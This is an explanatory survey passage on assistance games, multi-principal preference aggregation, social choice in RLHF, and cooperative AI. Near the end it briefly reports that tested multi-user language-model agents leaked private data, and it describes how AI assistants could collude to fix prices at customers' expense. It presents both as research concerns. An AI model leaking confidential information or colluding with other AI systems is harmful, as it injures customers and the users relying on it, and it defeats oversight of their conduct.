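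The robot sees the reward after every round. In the original assistance game it could not use past rewards, and a real assistant may have to guess how satisfied someone is. The preferences may change from round to round, but their sequence is fixed before play begins, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant whose behaviour changes what people want, as in Russell's example of the algorithm that makes its users' clicks more predictable. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. They didn't test the method with people.

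### People who are still finding out what they like

All these games assume that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards they have to learn by trying them. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, the robot decides which one to pull, and only the human sees the reward. One of the paper's examples is a person trying out different ways to organise a desk.

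If the person already knows which layout is best and only occasionally makes a mistake, the robot can use the one they suggest most often. This fails with someone who is still learning. Suppose the usual layout is always worth 0.5, and a new one is worth 1 on 80 percent of days and 0 on the rest. A person who tries the new layout on a bad day may give up on it. The robot then sees them suggest the usual layout every day, takes this as a settled preference, and permanently keeps that layout, losing an average of 0.3 a day compared with the new one.

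A better robot would set up the new layout several more times so that the person could judge it fairly. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot can reduce the average loss per round to zero in the long run, provided the person most often suggests whatever has worked best so far. To do this, the robot has to override some of the person's requests.

Someone who learns badly alone can be the easiest to help. Suppose a person repeats a choice after a success and switches at random after a failure. Alone, they never settle on the best arm. But if rewards are either 1 or 0, the robot can work out the last reward exactly from each suggestion, because the person repeats an arm only after a 1. The robot can then learn as well as if it saw the rewards. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this pair earned 3.5 points less than it would have by always choosing the best arm, while the best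 learner without a robot earned 3.2 less.

Chan and colleagues trained robots to assist several kinds of simulated learner and compared them with a robot that assumed the person already knew the best arm. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no robot:

| How the person learns | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best arm so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
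| Repeats after success, switches after failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Follows a rule that psychologists use to model people | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The last learner needed no help, and the imperfectly trained robot only hindered it. A robot that modeled the wrong kind of learner also did harm in many cases, so a robot needs to know how someone learns, not just that they are learning. All the people were simulated, and nobody knows which of these learning rules, if any, real users follow.

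In another version, the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets the human choose. The trained robot first tried the arms to give the human some experience, then watched what the human chose, and then pulled the arm it judged best. It skipped the first stage when it assumed the human already knew their preferences.

### People who are still learning the task

A person may know what they want but lack the skill to do it. A pilot who practises only with one good copilot may perform well with that copilot but poorly with any other or alone, like an agent trained by self-play.

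The drone-racing coach that Wang and colleagues built tries to prevent this by adjusting how much it steers:

command sent to the drone = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

At λ = 0 the learner flies unaided, and at λ = 1 the coach has full control. The coach chooses λ separately for each control, many times a second, so it can help a lot near a difficult gate and very little on an easy stretch. It estimates the learner's skill separately for each gate, based on how long they took to reach it. During training, it earned reward whenever a simulated learner's skill increased.

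Learners with this coach had 3.5 fewer failures per lap after training, compared with 2.0 and 1.1 fewer for those with the other two coaches. It was the only coach whose learners improved significantly in both lap time and failures. But each coach had only 11 learners, and the differences between coaches were not statistically significant (p-values from 0.09 to 0.16).

The study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted, because it measured skill over two laps before the training and two after it. Participants controlled only roll and yaw, while the software handled pitch and thrust, so they didn't learn to fly a drone entirely by themselves.

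## Several people steering one agent, and the link to cooperative AI

The assistance game models only one person's wishes, but a household robot may have to cook one dinner for a family that disagrees about food. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended the model to such cases in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In a *multi-principal assistance game*, each person knows their own payoffs, and the robot's objective combines everyone's, usually by adding them up. In the version they study most closely, people first show what they like by choosing among the options, and then the robot chooses for the group. The robot still has no goals of its own, but its objective now differs from each person's.

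### What Ben gains by exaggerating

Ana and Ben share a robot that has to choose between options A and B. Ana values A at 3, Ben values B at 2, and each values the other option at 0. If both report honestly, the robot picks A, for a total of 3. If Ben claims that B is worth 10, the robot picks B. Ben then gets 2 instead of 0, Ana gets nothing, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

Ana can respond by claiming 20, and soon the robot can't learn anything from either report. This problem doesn't come up with only one person, because misleading the robot about their payoffs would lower their own reward.

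The robot could ignore the size of people's claims and count votes. With two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. But two people who value B at 1 each would outvote Ana, who values A at 3. With three options, people also have a reason to lie again.

Suppose Ana and two others vote on dinner, and the robot breaks ties at random. Ana values curry at 0.5, pasta at 0.4 and salad at 0.1. If one of the others votes for pasta and the other for salad, her vote for curry produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for pasta instead, pasta wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by voting for her second choice.

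Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may have any preferences at all, every voting rule that can pick any of three or more options either sometimes rewards a dishonest vote or lets one fixed person decide. Gibbard later proved a similar result for rules that involve chance. Fickinger and colleagues apply both theorems to robots that learn from people's behaviour, and find that the theorems hold when the behaviour itself has little effect on people's payoffs.

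### When lying takes work

Suppose Ana and Ben each spend ten hours in a shared garden while a robot watches. The robot will then divide its own ten hours according to the average of how they divided theirs. Ben thinks he and the robot should each spend six hours on vegetables. Ana spends two hours on them. If Ben spends six, the robot will spend four, but if he spends all ten, the robot will spend the six he wants.

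A standard inverse reinforcement learning method that pools several people's demonstrations has the same weakness. In a follow-up, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that an algorithm can efficiently find the most useful misleading demonstration. In the first paper's simulations, whether a person gained by misleading the robot depended on the other person's tastes.

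But to deceive the robot, Ben has to spend four more hours on vegetables than he would like. A similar drawback can make Ana vote honestly. Suppose each voter has to eat the dish they vote for tonight, and the robot cooks the winning dish for everyone tomorrow. A vote for curry now gives Ana 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, while a vote for pasta gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

The follow-up calculates how often this helps when there are three voters and three options, and each person's values add up to 1. If voting has no cost, a third of all possible sets of values give a voter an occasional reason to lie. If the two meals matter equally, only a ninth do. (The first paper gives the difference between these shares as one ninth, but it is two ninths.)

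If people's own choices matter enough to them, lying never pays, whatever rule the robot uses. Let w be the weight a person gives to the direct results of their own choice, compared with the robot's later action. A lie costs them at least w times the gap between their best and second-best options. It can't gain them more than the largest possible payoff, so they have no reason to lie if:

w > largest possible payoff / smallest gap

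With payoffs of up to 1 and a gap of 0.1, w must exceed 10. Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement *collegial* when people earn enough of the reward through their own work to keep them honest.

The guarantee is therefore strongest when the robot has the least effect on the outcome. In the office game, the human made two items and the robot then made 90 or more. If two people with different needs shared that office, each would have a lot to gain by making two items that misled the robot about their needs.

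Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an offensive message has consequences for its author.

### Taking turns at the controls

Honest choices may still give the robot too little information. Suppose Ana values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it first, so a robot that sees only their favourites can't tell that it is best. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot that watches perfectly rational people and then settles on one option can keep losing reward at a constant rate when it serves several people, but not when it serves one.

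Their proposed method shares control of the robot in a way that reveals people's lower choices too. With M options, it works like this:

1. In each round, every person picks an option. The robot carries it out only if that person hasn't picked it before.
2. An option earns 1 point for each new pick in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on.
3. After each round, there is a small chance that the robot stops and settles on an option at random. Over M rounds, these chances add up to one half.
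4. If the robot gets through all M rounds, it settles on an option with probability proportional to its points.

Picking the same option twice earns nothing, so people move on to their second and third choices. Fickinger and colleagues argue that people will pick in their true order because they prefer to have good things sooner. A very patient person would lose less by picking in a misleading order.

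If each person's values for the M options add up to 1, the best option's total value is at most a constant times √(M log M) times the average total this method achieves. For 100 options, the square root is about 21, whereas the best option's total can be 100 times the average total from choosing at random.

That is a worst-case guarantee, and the method can do worse than chance in a particular case. If Ana and Ben each work through all three options, the compromise gets 1 point and the other two get 4/3 each. The robot then settles on the compromise only 30 percent of the time, because it has learned the order of their preferences but not that both like the compromise nearly as much as their favourite.

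### Disagreeing about the facts

People who share a machine may also have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

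If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before they see the cake, both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi showed that when people share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell prove that when beliefs differ, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot has since observed.

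Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10. With the original weights, splitting would have scored 20 and giving Alice the whole cake 15. The arithmetic is like Bayes' rule, but it changes how much each person's interests count.

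Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, for a total of 54, although no division of the cake is worth more than 40 and the bet yields only 30. The expected total is so high because both are confident of winning, and one of them must be wrong. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob would rather have half, so the policy works only if he can't back out. Critch and Russell acknowledge that participants must remain willing to honour the agreement. They hope that such shared systems might appeal to countries that would otherwise race to build their own.

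### Raters as voters

RLHF also combines many people's preferences, whether or not its developers think of it as voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose the method of combining them deliberately. They recommend drawing on *social choice theory*, which studies how groups can turn individual preferences into decisions. One of their examples has 23 voters:

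| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), another prefers B to C (13 to 10), and a third prefers C to A (15 to 8). Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners. Nash learning from human feedback would give a mixture if nothing held it close to the original model:

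| Method | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instant run-off | Drops the option with the fewest first places, then compares the other two | A |
| Ranked pairs | Ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle | B |
| Borda count | Gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second | C |
| Nash learning | Finds the equilibrium between two competing policies | B 64%, A 27%, C 9% |

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule for combining people's rankings always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two, then one person's ranking must determine the result.

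Ordinary RLHF would choose C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores if it has unlimited comparisons and can score each answer separately. Fitting the model makes each answer's predicted average win rate match its actual one, so the answer that wins most often gets the highest score. C has the fewest first places, but only four voters rank it last, and the Borda count tends to favour such broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Many developers keep only the majority's pick for each pair before fitting the model. In this example, each answer would then win one comparison and all three would tie.

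A real reward model can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the winner under the Borda count. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a vote in which a Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52 to 48. Suppose the ballot instead lists the Indian restaurant's two floors separately, and everyone slightly prefers the ground floor. The Chinese restaurant then gets 52 × 2 = 104 points, but the Indian ground floor gets 48 × 2 + 52 × 1 = 148 and wins. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the training data can affect which answer the model learns to prefer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers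 that have many close neighbours, but developers must then decide which answers count as close.

Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent or disagree strongly. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two comparisons per person instead of one can be enough to tell these cases apart. They also describe worst-case results for how far a method can fall short of the best average payoff. When raters' choices depend sharply on their payoffs, ordinary reward learning can do about twice as badly as Nash learning, or possibly worse, and no method has a better guarantee than Nash learning.

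### Raters who want to win

Raters can also misreport their preferences to influence the model. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The average is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls to 4, which is closer to their honest rating. If the developers use the median instead, the result is 6 either way, so lying doesn't help. But the median ignores how strongly people feel. A person the answer would seriously harm has no more influence than someone who finds it a little dull.

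*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest rater can severely harm the results of one existing method for combining diverse preferences. In the paper's example, the rater shifts the policy in their favour by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody, including themselves. However, a method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case with k raters, at most 1/k of the best possible average payoff. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that such a method must either follow one fixed rater, whom all the others may disagree with, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be bad.

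Their own method fits a separate reward function for each rater and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. Raters gain little by lying, and the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The method avoids the 1/k limit only by assuming that a policy can adjust each feature independently, which is false for an assistant that can't be both brief and thorough.

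Conitzer and colleagues suggest several other ways to use social choice. A panel could rank the answers to each prompt, and a voting rule could combine the rankings before anyone trains a reward model. A model could also predict how a representative sample of people would rate each answer, so that a vote could be simulated while the assistant is running. On a divisive question, the assistant could list the few answers that together best represent people.

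These methods determine what an assistant should do for people in general, but a workplace assistant may have to deal with several particular people at once. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models in such situations in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. The tasks included following conflicting instructions from a chief executive and an engineer, and guarding a salary database. The tests specified whose instructions took priority and who could see what, so the models didn't have to weigh anyone's interests. Even so, leading models often failed to prioritise consistently when instructions conflicted, and leaked more private information as conversations went on.

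### Where assistance games fit in cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines *cooperative AI* as research that tries to help individuals, whether humans or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This research covers machines that cooperate with people or with each other, and tools that help people cooperate. The paper groups the abilities needed for cooperation under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

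Dafoe and colleagues arrange games by how far the players' interests agree, from pure common interest to pure conflict. Most games fall in between and have *mixed motives*. An assistance game belongs at the common-interest end because its players have identical payoffs, though they have unequal information. The players still have to understand each other and communicate, which includes learning conventions. Cooperative AI largely takes each agent's preferences as given, whereas alignment research tries to give a machine the preferences its user intends. Dafoe and colleagues call getting a machine to serve a person a "vertical" problem, and they see cooperative AI as mainly about "horizontal" problems between several people whose preferences all count.

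Solving the vertical problem for each person can leave the horizontal one untouched. Suppose Ana and Ben work for rival firms, and each has an assistant that serves them perfectly. Each assistant can share some useful data or hold it back, with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use for the *prisoner's dilemma*:

| | Ben's assistant shares | Ben's assistant holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant shares | Ana 1, Ben 1 | Ana −0.5, Ben 1.5 |
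| Ana's assistant holds back | Ana 1.5, Ben −0.5 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

Ana gets more if her assistant holds back, whatever Ben's assistant does, and the same is true for Ben. So both assistants hold back and both people get 0, although each could have had 1. Neither assistant has misunderstood its user, so better inference about θ wouldn't help.

A binding commitment would lead both assistants to share. If Ana's assistant can commit to sharing exactly when Ben's does, Ben gets 1 if his assistant shares and 0 if it doesn't, so it shares. Something has to make the promise credible, such as a contract or a reputation. An assistance game doesn't need this for the same purpose, because neither player can gain at the other's expense by breaking a promise.

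Assistance games also leave out bargaining, because their players have identical payoffs and so no conflict over how to divide the gains. Suppose two assistants, each serving a different user, are both trying to book the same meeting room. If both give way and look for another time, each user gets 1. If only one insists, its user gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. If both insist, both users get 0. Each assistant benefits if the other believes it will insist, so neither can simply trust the other's messages.

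In two recent experiments, AI agents negotiate with people or help them negotiate. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) introduces a game of conquest in which four players negotiate while competing for territory. Some games have one human and three AI agents. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), three people trade with each other and can use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that negotiates for them. The experiment tests whether this help increases the whole group's gains as well as the individual's.

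The 2020 agenda led to the creation of a $15 million foundation, according to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation launched a $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British research agency. Topics at its summer school that August included fair bargaining, choosing among several equilibria, and using language models to write proposals that groups with conflicting preferences could accept. The foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) also lists detecting collusion between AI systems as a promising research area. Dafoe and colleagues had warned that agents can use their skill at cooperating to exclude or coerce others. If Ana and Ben sell the same product, for example, assistants that are good at making and keeping agreements could fix prices, raising both sellers' profits at their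 customers' expense.
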